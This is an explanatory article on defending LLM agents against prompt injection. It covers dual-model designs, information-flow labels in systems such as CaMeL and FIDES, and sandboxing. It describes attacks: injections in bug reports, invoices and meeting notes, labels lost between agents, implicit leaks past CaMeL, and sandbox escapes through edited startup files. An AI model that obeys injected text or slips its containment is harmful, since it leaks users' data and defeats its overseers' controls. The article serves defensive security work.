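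Where constrained decoding isn't available, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest checking the finished answer and asking the model to try again if it is invalid. The harness must then keep invalid answers away from the privileged model, because an error message that quotes the rejected text would pass the injection to it.

### How much an answer can carry

Information theory gives a limit on how much a hijacked quarantined model can communicate. Let X be the attacker's text and Y the answer that passes the check. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses the standard measure of how much Y reveals about X, called mutual information:

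I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, before the attacker's text is known. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the text is known. If the answer has a finite number of possible values, H(Y | X) can't be negative, so I(X; Y), which equals H(Y) − H(Y | X), is at most H(Y).

If the schema permits k answers, H(Y) is largest when they are all equally likely. Each then has probability 1/k, and

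H(Y) = −k × (1/k) × log₂(1/k) = log₂ k

A yes/no answer carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A score from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values and carries at most about 3.5 bits. When an answer has several fields, their limits add up, so two such scores carry at most about 6.9 bits.

Costa and colleagues use this limit to handle the meeting request. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns true if one of them requests a meeting and false otherwise. The privileged model reads that single bit and decides whether to continue. If it does, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, and the harness uses them to create the event without showing them to the privileged model. But the calendar event then contains text written by a stranger, which another agent may read later, as Gemini did in the attack that Miggo found.

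The limit applies to each answer separately. If the privileged model asks 100 yes/no questions about the same document, the answers can carry 100 bits. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of arrays because a long list of numbers could encode a sentence. They consider a single integer safe because it can't express a command. But an integer with no upper bound has no finite k, so a developer who wants to limit the information also has to set a range.

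The same calculation can limit how much private data leaks. *L3M* describes two agents, one with access to a project's private source code and another that can search the web. If the first sends the second one message of exactly *k* bytes, at most 8*k* bits about the code can leave, however many pages the second agent visits. The message must always have the same length, because a varying length would itself convey information. So could the timing and number of messages, and any files the agents share. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit.

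Free text can carry far more information than a choice from an enumeration. Thirty characters drawn from letters, digits and underscores can hold about 179 bits, and they can form words that a model may interpret as an instruction. With an enumeration, the attacker can choose only among labels that the developer wrote, so even a list of a thousand can't contain a new instruction.

### Valid answers that are false

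A single bit is enough to cause harm if it authorises a payment. Format checks limit what an attacker can express, but they can't establish whether an answer is true. The following schema for a hypothetical invoice reader shows the problem:

| Field | Rule | False answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an invoice? | True or false | True, for an advertisement |
| Currency | EUR, GBP or USD | GBP, for a bill in dollars |
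| Amount | From 0.01 to 500.00 | 500.00, for a bill of 50.00 |
| Invoice number | At most 12 digits | The number of a different invoice |
| Account to pay | Valid account format | The attacker's own account |

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception, which they treat as a separate threat from prompt injection. To test the method, they built a shopping agent that reads product reviews. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The agent takes the median of each score and counts the reviews. One hijacked review among many can barely move a median, but an attacker who writes more than half of the reviews can set it.

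In the test, the researchers added an injection to one review of the product the user wanted, with a claim that the product was banned and an instruction to leave the page. Without protection, the agent passed over the product in 31.7% of the cases where it would otherwise have chosen it, but this never happened with protection. The researchers didn't write the injection to falsify the scores, so the test doesn't show how well the agent would withstand an attacker who tried to falsify them.

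A developer should assume that the attacker can choose any value the schema permits. Costa and colleagues suggest a fixed list of tasks for an email assistant, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. An attacker could make the quarantined model select "forward email" when the user wanted nothing forwarded. The assistant is safe only if the rest of the plan makes every option on the list acceptable, for example by fixing who can receive a forwarded email.

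### Coding agents

Strict formats hamper coding agents most, because much of the information they need is prose and code written by strangers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that reads online documentation, installs software packages and commits code. An injection in the documentation could make it write insecure code, import a malicious package or leak private data in a commit.

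A person who approves each sensitive action could easily miss such an attack. The hijacked agent can add a line of code that imports the malicious package and leave the user to install it when the program fails to run.

The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer has a quarantined model convert the documentation into a formal description of the functions that the coding agent can call. The description must follow strict rules, which might limit function names to 30 characters, for example. The agent sees no explanations or examples in ordinary language. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an injection is unlikely to survive this conversion. Willison, in a 2025 commentary on their paper, is less sure. He imagines a function called `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which fits within the limit and refers to a command that deletes files. The harness could replace function names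 with numbers, but the agent would then lose the clues that accurate names provide.

Jacob and colleagues removed free text from the handover altogether in an agent that fixes bugs. It works in four stages:

1. A quarantined model reads the bug report and explores a copy of the code. It returns the type of bug and the likely scale of the repair, both chosen from fixed lists, along with the places in the code that seem relevant. It identifies each place by a file number, a first and last line, and a role from another list, such as "region suspected to contain the bug".
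2. A planner that hasn't seen the bug report examines a clean copy of the code and writes three possible plans.
3. A quarantined judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged model repairs another clean copy, using the list of places and the chosen plan.

The researchers added an instruction to each bug report to create an unrelated file. An unprotected agent did so in 98.9% of runs, and the protected agent never did. But the protected agent fixed only 45.0% of the bugs, compared with 68.3% for the unprotected one. The researchers attribute the difference to the importance of natural language in bug reports. A list of line numbers, for example, can't explain what the program should have done. They also needed considerable testing to find a format that worked this well.

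The protection assumes that the code contains no injections. The planner and the privileged model both read the code directly, and many projects include code from third parties. Even if the code is clean, a malicious bug report could make the quarantined model classify a working security check as a logic flaw and give its exact location. Every value would pass the format check, and the privileged model might weaken or remove the security check while trying to fix the supposed bug.

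## The case for tracking where each value came from

Splitting an agent into two models can stop a stranger's text from determining the next action, but the text can still supply a false value, such as the attacker's account number in place of the supplier's. Nothing in the numbers themselves shows which is the supplier's, but the harness can distinguish them if it tracks where each one came from.

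In information-flow control, the harness labels each piece of data with its source and how secret it is, and keeps those labels attached as the agent copies, summarises and combines the data. It then blocks any flow that breaks the rules for those labels. For example, an account number from a stranger's invoice keeps its label after two models have handled it, so ordinary code can block a payment to that account.

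### Labels and joins

In 1976 Dorothy Denning described security labels as an ordered set, with the order written ⊑ and read as "may flow to". The simplest labels for secrecy are L for public data and H for secret data. Public data may go to a secret place but not the reverse, so L ⊑ H. For integrity, they are T for trusted and U for untrusted. Trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data must not pass as trusted, so T ⊑ U.

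Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace the two kinds of label to two classic security models. The Bell–LaPadula model keeps sensitive data away from destinations not permitted to receive it. The Biba model stops low-integrity data from influencing actions that require higher integrity.

When an agent combines two values, the result gets their join, written ⊔. This is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both:

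L ⊔ H = H  and  T ⊔ U = U

A system can track both trust and secrecy by giving each value a pair of labels. If an agent summarises a trusted secret memo together with an untrusted public web page, the label of the summary is (T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H), so the harness treats the summary as both untrusted and secret.

Two levels are too coarse for most offices. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list people. One kind lists everyone who may read a document, and joining two of these labels keeps only the people on both lists. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Another kind lists everyone who could have written a document, and joining two of these labels combines the lists, because anyone on either list could have influenced the summary.

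### The rule for a tool call

The harness checks the labels just before it runs a tool. The data's secrecy must not exceed what the recipient may see, and its integrity must meet what the tool requires. Suppose an argument has the set of permitted readers S, and the call would deliver it to the set of people R. The secrecy check is

R ⊆ S

For a consequential action, Costa and colleagues also require the whole call to be trusted. Let ℓ₀ be the integrity label of the decision to make the call, which depends on what the model had read by then, and let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the labels of the arguments. The integrity check is

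ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

A tool call fails this check if any of its arguments is untrusted. A developer can relax the check for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a message's recipient to be trusted but allowing its body to include text from a web search.

With only the secrecy check, an injection could still make the agent send a message, but only with data that the recipients may read. The agent could still send a secret to the wrong person if it had only the integrity check, but only when no untrusted data had influenced the call. Costa and colleagues assume such a disclosure is intentional, though a model can also disclose a secret by mistake.

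### Noninterference

The strongest goal of information-flow control is noninterference. For secrecy, this means changing secret inputs never changes what a public observer can see. For integrity, it means changing untrusted inputs never changes a trusted output.

To define it formally, let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the user's data, and write d₁ =_L d₂ if they agree on everything public. A program P, which turns one state into another, satisfies noninterference for secrecy if

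d₁ =_L d₂ ⟹ P(d₁) =_L P(d₂), for all d₁ and d₂

Suppose two states differ only in the user's salary. If the agent publishes the same posts in both, nobody can learn the salary from them.

Many useful agents have to break this rule. An agent that pays invoices must take the amount from the invoice, so a stranger's text has to influence a consequential action. Developers therefore either prove a weaker guarantee or allow specific exceptions.

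### How CaMeL runs a request

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in March 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It adds labels to the dual-model pattern, in which a privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads untrusted data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

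1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for it in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model as it would call any function. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
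4. The interpreter attaches "capabilities" to every value. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, which grant access to a file, these are labels that record the value's sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call.

The first three steps protect the choice of actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity: the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. The capabilities and policies protect the data passed to each call.

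Willison points out a side benefit for privacy. Extracting facts is easier than planning, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own device. The company that hosts the privileged model would then never see the user's documents.

### One request, label by label

Debenedetti and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he asked for in their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

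The labels below are hypothetical. Suppose the user, Bob and an outside contractor called Carol can all read and edit the notes. The document is a draft contract that the user wrote and has shared only with Bob.

| Variable | How the program gets it | Who could have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Finds the latest meeting notes | User, Bob, Carol | User, Bob, Carol |
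| `doc_name` | Quarantined model reads `notes` | User, Bob, Carol | User, Bob, Carol |
| `address` | Quarantined model reads `notes` | User, Bob, Carol | User, Bob, Carol |
| `document` | Fetches the file called `doc_name` | User, Bob, Carol | User, Bob |

Only the user wrote the draft, but anyone who edited the notes could have changed which file the program fetched. The last row therefore lists all three people as possible influences. The readers it lists are the people allowed to read both the draft and the notes.

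The program then calls the email tool with `address` and `document`. A secrecy policy checks whether the address belongs to someone who is allowed to read the document. If nobody has tampered with the notes, the address is Bob's and the email goes out. If Carol has replaced Bob's address with her own, the policy denies the call because she isn't allowed to read the draft. If she has instead replaced the document's name with the name of the user's salary letter, the policy denies the call because Bob isn't allowed to read the letter.

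But Carol could name a different file that Bob is allowed to read. The secrecy policy would then allow the call, and Bob would get the wrong document. An integrity policy could prevent this by requiring the recipient and attachment to come from trusted sources, but it would also block the honest request, since both come from notes that Carol can edit. Willison describes a compromise in which the system sends to known addresses without asking and asks the user about any other, but that wouldn't catch the wrong attachment.

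### Labelling the planner's context in FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before any tool has returned data. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, so its planning model can choose each step after the previous one has run. FIDES therefore has to label the planner's context, which is the whole conversation the model has read so far. The context's label is the join of its messages' labels, and any tool call the model proposes inherits that label.

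If such an agent read one untrusted email, all its later consequential actions would fail the integrity check. To prevent this, FIDES compares the label of each tool result with that of the context before the model sees the result. If part of the result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In a list of emails, for example, the model might see timestamps that outsiders can't alter, but only variable names for the subjects and bodies.

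For Bob's request, FIDES would hide the text of the notes in a variable. The planner would call the quarantined model to extract the address and document name into further variables, and the context would stay trusted. The address would still be untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the email in FIDES too.

The planner can also inspect a hidden variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label, which may block later actions. To reduce this blocking, FIDES can include an answer's type in its label, so that a policy can let an untrusted true-or-false value influence an action but not an untrusted sentence.

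Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's policies can express requirements that a comparison of two labels can't. But CaMeL's protection depends on someone having written a correct and complete policy for each tool.

Both systems also depend on correct labels. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates were labelled trusted, and FIDES hid a description labelled untrusted. The model judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no rule. The researchers had labelled a field untrusted only if at least one attack in their benchmark targeted it, but a real attacker could use other fields, such as the amount, which an outsider chooses when paying money into the account.

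### Information that leaks through decisions

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, give the example of a program that emails an outsider the word "rich!" if an account balance is above some threshold. This is an implicit flow, because the message doesn't contain the balance but its arrival reveals that the balance is above the threshold.

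CaMeL blocks this simple version. Its interpreter keeps a label for the branch of the program it is running, known as the program-counter label. The branch depends on the balance, so the interpreter treats the email as secret. But Garby and colleagues show that a slightly longer program escapes the check. It starts with two public variables, `rich` and `tmp`, both set to true:

1. If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets `tmp` to false.
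2. If `tmp` is still true, the program sets `rich` to false.
3. If `rich` is still true, the program sends the email.

For a rich customer, the first step changes `tmp` and gives it a secret label. The program then skips the second step, so the interpreter never gives `rich` a secret label. The third step tests `rich`, which still looks public, and the email goes out. For a poorer customer, the second step sets `rich` to false and no email goes out. An outsider can therefore learn whether the customer is rich.

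In CaMeL, the privileged model writes code without reading any outsider's text, so an attacker would have trouble getting it to write the program in this example, which shows a gap in the guarantee more than a ready-made attack.

Garby and colleagues found another leak outside the interpreter. When a program fails, ordinary Python code that doesn't track labels starts another attempt. Whether a policy blocked the first attempt may reveal one bit about a secret. An attacker who could keep triggering retries could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

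FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than full noninterference because it doesn't cover implicit flows. For any fixed sequence of steps, changing the secret data can't change the public results, but the secret data may still affect which sequence the agent follows. Someone who sees the tool calls may therefore learn a little from the agent's decisions. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because full noninterference would in effect ban the agent from using tools that write anything public once it had used a tool that can read secrets.

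### A proof for whole agents

Garby and colleagues want a stronger guarantee while still letting agents write and run code. They designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language in which every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. If a branch that depends on a secret tries to add a message to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the run. Relabelling the conversation as secret at that point wouldn't be enough, because the conversation would stay public on runs that skip the branch, just as `rich` stayed public in the example above.

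Stopping a run can reveal something about the secret. The theorem therefore allows secrets to affect whether a program finishes, but nothing else that the observer can see. It also has to account for probabilities, since a model may give different answers to the same prompt.

Take two starting states that look the same to an observer. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that a run from each state ends in the observable outcome q. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem shows that there is always a third set of probabilities ω, also adding up to at most 1, such that

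μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q), for every outcome q

In other words, the two sets of outcomes could be made identical just by letting more runs finish. If all runs already finish, μ and ν must be equal. Otherwise there is a limit on how far apart they can be:

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (probability of not finishing from the first state + the same probability from the second)

If 4% of runs from one state and 6% from the other never finish, the left side is at most 0.05.

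Garby and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, software that verifies mathematical arguments. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model generates during a run, and the verified interpreter is also the harness that calls the model. But the theorem assumes the initial labels are correct. If a tool wrongly labels a stranger's file as trusted, an injection in the file can still influence a payment.

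Their agent, Randori, also avoids CaMeL's problem with retries. It runs its program in a simulated environment and corrects any errors there before running the program on the real data, so an error caused by a stranger's text never reaches the model that writes the program.

### Labels that block everything

Joins can only make a label more restrictive. A language model may use anything in its prompt, so a cautious harness must label each answer with the join of everything the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the result as label explosion, in which all data ends up with every label and tracking becomes pointless. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) credits the dual-model pattern with reducing this problem, because it keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context. Costa and colleagues mention another remedy, identifying the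 messages that influenced an answer and regenerating it from those alone.

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) look for ways to let a blocked agent continue. They prove that if a call is blocked because the agent's label is too secret or too untrusted, reading more data cannot unblock it. Someone has to approve the call, or trusted software has to transform the data, for example by removing personal details. The agent can also avoid the problem by doing the risky reading in a disposable branch.

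The harness creates a branch by giving a child agent a copy of the current conversation. The child reads the untrusted page, so only the child's label becomes more restrictive. It returns one answer from a fixed set, and the parent continues with its own conversation and label unchanged. This gives an ordinary agent the benefit of a quarantined model when it needs one, without a permanent second model. The answer can still be false, and discarding the child doesn't undo anything it did to outside systems.

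APPA checks each call before and after it runs. Kravchenko and colleagues illustrate the first check with a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. A harness that checked only the agent's current label would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read anything secret yet. APPA calculates the label the agent would have after reading the ledger, and blocks the call. The second check examines the tool's output before the model reads it, since a tool may return something its developer didn't declare.

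### Exceptions to the labels

Even with branches, an agent may need to send out a secret or act on untrusted text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes two kinds of controlled exception. Declassification permits the release of specified sensitive information, and endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose.

These exceptions can bring back the risks the labels were meant to remove, so developers try to make them narrow. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents under access controls, each release can be used only once, for one exact payload from one sender to one destination. If the underlying data changes, the agent needs a new release. The system does not control what the recipient does with the data.

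Garby and colleagues object to the exception in FIDES that lets short answers through. A reviewer looking at a run can't tell whether a value passed because the developer intended it or because something leaked. In the LLMbda calculus, a program has to mark each endorsement with the word `endorse`. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing untrusted data can't weaken the protection of secrets, though it does weaken integrity, as intended. Randori's model may put endorsements in the programs it writes. It does so before seeing any real outside data, but the researchers warn that overuse could let injections through.

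*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) limits each exception to a single field of a tool call. Suppose a coding agent reads a failed test's log, which an attacker may have influenced. Trusted code can extract the name of the faulty file, check it and release it for use in the `file_path` field. This release doesn't allow text from the log to fill in the approval field or determine which tool runs. The agent may quote the log in a comment, but the comment's text counts as untrusted again if another agent reads it later.

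Checking fields isn't enough when a field contains a database command, a shell script or a change to a program, because such text has effects of its own when something runs it. The system therefore requires authority for three things:

- the values in the protected fields
- the exact effect of any text that the tool will interpret
- the decision to carry out the action at this moment

All three must refer to the same record of the proposed action. An approval for one code change can't authorise another, and a message in a log can't make the agent repeat a change. But the system doesn't check whether an authorised code change is good.

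### Labels across sessions and between agents

If an agent saves data without its label, an attack can stay in memory and take effect in a later session. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice from Acme, then asks it on Tuesday to pay the invoice. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and an injected instruction.

The SPA system saves the invoice with its labels. On Tuesday, the planner sees only a description of the saved item, so the injected instruction can't influence the plan. The planner writes one complete plan, and SPA checks every flow in it, including implicit flows, before any tool runs. The account number is still untrusted on Tuesday, so SPA rejects a plan that would use it in a payment. It would reject the same plan for a legitimate invoice. A payment agent built this way would need a trusted source for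 the account number, such as the company's list of suppliers.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. Another agent read the applications from a database that contained an injection. The coordinator inserted the summary into its instructions for a notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent then sent Julie the summary and also emailed it to the attacker's address.

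Each agent followed its own plan correctly. The error came from treating untrusted data as trusted once it reached the next agent, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. They ran CaMeL without policies on data, but policies would probably have helped little here, because the attacker's address reached the notification agent as part of its user's request.

Multi-CaMeL uses separate channels for instructions and data. The receiving agent's planner can read only the trusted instructions, and the data arrives in variables that keep their labels.

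### Who writes the rules

Someone still has to decide which sources to trust and what each tool may do. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's users must write and maintain security policies. This worries Willison, who finds such policies hard to think through even after two decades of work on application security. He hopes for good default settings and a clear interface.

CaMeLoT makes it possible to test a policy against a plan before the plan does anything. Nikolaou and colleagues use temporal logic, which describes what must hold at different points in a run. One of their rules for payments is

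AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path". The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. It is easy to write and would stop the Acme invoice attack, but a company that pays amounts taken from invoices would have to relax it.

CaMeLoT's software translates the agent's program into a map of its possible paths and searches them for a violation. If it finds one, it sends a description of that path to the privileged model, which can repair the program. The map allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the software may reject some safe programs. SPA doesn't allow repairs. If a plan fails its check, the request ends, because Girrens and Wang don't want an unsafe plan to be revised until it passes. CaMeLoT's feedback seems less risky than this concern suggests, since no tool has run yet and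 the feedback can't contain tool results. An attacker could still influence the planner through a malicious tool description, which Girrens and Wang include in their threat model.

The programming language affects how much can be checked before a program runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of Python, such as variables whose type can change during a run, make strong guarantees difficult. It recommends using a language designed for security. SPA has since taken this approach, using a planning language with only six kinds of step.

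Many existing tools come without labels. APPA lets a company add them gradually. Data from an unlabelled tool gets the label "unknown", and the agent can work with it until a check depends on its secrecy or integrity. Approved software must then assign a label within limits set in advance, or the check fails.

FlowSeal labels private data using records of ownership. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* because they found that models often fail to detect when they are disclosing something. In one of their attacks, an outsider asks an agent to clean up a page that mixes true and false records about a person. The agent refuses to delete some entries, which reveals that they are true.

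FlowSeal labels each sensitive record with its owner. Whenever the agent tries to write or share something, code outside the model intercepts the call and checks its destination. Code can't easily detect whether a paraphrase or a deletion reveals a record, so FlowSeal uses a separate model to compare the protected records with the proposed output. That model can make mistakes, but it isn't given the attacker's conversation, and the attacker can't persuade the agent to skip the check. FlowSeal protects only secrecy, and Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection to better models and filters, so it would not stop an agent from paying a false invoice.

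## The case for confining the environment

A harness can track where a value came from only while the value stays in variables and tool calls that the harness controls. But coding agents often write and run scripts, which can open files and network connections without making another tool call. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's AI Red Team points out that an application can check a command before it starts but can't control the other programs that the command launches. Attackers exploit this by using an approved program to start a forbidden one.

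The operating system can control the programs an agent starts, because each one must go through it to open a file or a connection. A sandbox sets its limits at this level or below, so they apply to all of those programs.

### A limit that holds whatever the cause

Anthropic prioritizes the environment over the model because a boundary there works regardless of what causes the failure. For example, if a password never enters the sandbox, the agent can't leak it from there, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model's search for a shortcut.

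In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) designs a sandbox for coding agents, assuming that the agent is hostile, for whatever reason, and fully controls everything inside the sandbox. The designer therefore doesn't need to predict attacks, but does need to know exactly what the agent can reach.

The best evidence for confining the environment is an internal Anthropic exercise in which a pasted prompt led to the theft of cloud credentials. Because the request came from the user, Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, through a file rule hiding the credentials or a network rule blocking the upload.

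Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries. One protects the user's computer from the agent. The other keeps files inside the sandbox from leaking and protects outside systems from attacks launched from it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs both network and file limits. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send away any key it can read. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox, for example by altering a system file, and get network access.

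### Three kinds of sandbox

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the disk, memory and network, and a program must make a request, called a system call, to use them. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles these requests.

Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux restrict programs that run directly on the user's machine (the host), whose kernel handles their requests and enforces the limits. This kind of sandbox can start very quickly. *Sandlock* (2026) describes another one, designed to start in less than 10 milliseconds because an agent may run a Python command that takes only 50 milliseconds, and setting up a container for that would be out of proportion.

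But an attacker who finds an exploitable bug in the host's kernel may be able to take over the whole machine. The protection also depends on the settings. According to its documentation, bubblewrap has no security policy of its own, so the program that calls it determines how much protection the user gets.

A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but an ordinary container still shares the host's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel, the Sentry, which runs as an ordinary program. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry handles every system call itself and never passes one straight to the host. The Sentry can use only a few host functions. It generally can't open new files or network sockets on the host, and a companion process called the Gofer manages files for it. To reach the host, an attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then find another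 flaw in the host functions it can use. However, programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and some programs don't work because the Sentry lacks a feature they need.

A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over its kernel controls only the virtual machine, and must still break through the hypervisor, the software that simulates the hardware, to reach the host. Booting a full virtual machine takes time, so developers have built stripped-down versions called microVMs. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives each of an agent's jobs a new microVM using Firecracker, which starts in a few hundred milliseconds at most. Amazon also uses Firecracker to run customers' code.

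| Sandbox | Examples | What the protection depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Seatbelt, bubblewrap | The host's kernel and the settings | Little delay, but some tools won't run |
| Container with its own user-space kernel | gVisor | The Sentry and the limits on it | Slower system calls, missing features |
| Virtual machine | Firecracker, Apple's Virtualization framework | The hypervisor and its simulated devices | Start-up time and memory |

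None of these reliably prevents side-channel attacks, in which one program infers another's secrets from the behaviour of shared hardware. gVisor relies on the host to defend against them.

Specialists disagree about how to rank isolation methods. NVIDIA prefers full virtualisation and considers gVisor better than a shared kernel but potentially weaker than a virtual machine. gVisor's developers reply that virtualisation hardware doesn't by itself make a system more secure, because the software that simulates devices can be more complex than a system call and can also contain exploitable bugs. Prasakis considers microVMs stronger than containers, but thinks a comparison with Seatbelt depends on which attacks the designer expects and needs a separate study.

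Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, is more pessimistic about agents that are skilled at hacking. He quotes a tester who tried to contain the model GPT 5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine isn't enough, since even a harmless-looking feature such as a display gives the agent something to attack. This is a reason to remove features the agent doesn't need, as microVMs do. Simpler sandboxes are still useful, because many attacks don't require a kernel flaw. For example, an agent with open network access can send a file out with an ordinary web request, even from inside the strongest virtual machine.

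A single grade for a sandbox is therefore misleading. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, recommends a scheme that scores seven layers separately from 0 to 4, including files, network and credentials. A layer scores 1 if the program inside can ignore the restriction. Some sandboxes, for instance, use a setting to direct programs' traffic through a filter, but a hostile program can ignore that setting. A layer scores 3 if the kernel enforces the restriction and nothing can reverse it during the run. Buyers often can't work out these scores themselves. Willison complains that sandbox products rarely have enough documentation for him to judge how far to trust them.

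### Control over files

To give a sandboxed agent access to a folder on the host, the developer mounts it, which makes the folder appear inside the sandbox. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general office work, offers three modes:

- Read-only lets the agent read files without changing them.
- Read-write lets it change them as well.
- Read-write-no-delete lets it change files but not delete them.

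The last mode suits an agent that reorganises or edits documents, though an agent that can write to a file may still ruin its contents. The harness also has to check where a path leads, because a permitted folder may contain a symbolic link (a kind of shortcut to another location) that points to a forbidden folder. Anthropic advises developers to follow such links before checking whether a path is allowed.

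Default limits on reading can be much looser than those on writing. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, says that commands can write only to the current project folder but can read the whole computer, except for certain denied directories. Users have to add a rule to hide the rest of their home folder. With the pasted prompt, the default network limits would block the upload, but the agent might still be able to read the credentials.

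An agent that can write files outside its project may be able to escape its sandbox. Some files run automatically when a user opens a terminal, and others tell programs where to send data. If an agent changes one of these, the change may take effect later in a program that runs outside any sandbox. NVIDIA therefore wants the operating system to block such writes.

A developer can also prevent the agent from changing the original files. In *Steerability via constraints* (2026), the sandbox mounts a code repository read-only, and the agent makes its own copy to work on. *Sandlock* lets the harness collect an agent's changes and show a preview before someone keeps or discards them. Both designs protect the original from accidental damage, but a person or a test still has to decide whether the new version is good.

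### Disposable sandboxes

A sandbox that runs for weeks collects downloaded packages, scripts, cached passwords and code from earlier projects. An attacker who hijacks the agent then has more to steal, and may find something left behind by an earlier attack. NVIDIA suggests destroying the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends one sandbox per session, because a shared sandbox can carry material from one user's session into another's. Its example configuration also makes the system's own files read-only, runs the agent without administrator rights and limits its resource use. Discarding a sandbox after its session doesn't help if the agent saves its memory elsewhere and loads it into the next sandbox.

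### Control over the network

A default-deny rule blocks every connection except those to listed destinations. Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes requests on. The proxy compares each requested hostname with the list and prompts the user about any new one, and a script in the sandbox can't avoid this check.

This proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can check the hostname a program gives but not the data the program sends. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach an unlisted server by misstating its destination, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. An organisation can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects requests. NVIDIA also recommends limiting which servers programs can use to translate domain names into network addresses, because the lookups can carry data.

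A proxy for one service can enforce more specific rules. The version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers communicates with code repositories only through such a proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is uploading code only to the branch set for the session, which a list of hostnames couldn't do. It then adds the real access token, which never enters the sandbox.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* gives some evidence that network limits work. It covers six months of attacks on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. Where egress controls were strict, the testers couldn't connect directly to the machine and had to do everything by persuading the agent, which was slower and less reliable. But they could often get secrets anyway, because the agent could read them and repeated them in the chat, a permitted channel that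 the network rule didn't cover. The report gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how large the benefit was.

### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic compared the sandboxes it had built for three products and recommended matching the strength of isolation to how well the user can supervise the agent.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | Anyone using the chatbot | Software developer | Office worker |
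| Where code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Boundary | gVisor container | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Hypervisor |
| Files that code can change | Temporary files for one session | The project folder | Folders the user has mounted with write access |
| What the user must judge | Nothing about the sandbox | Commands that need more access | Which folders to share |

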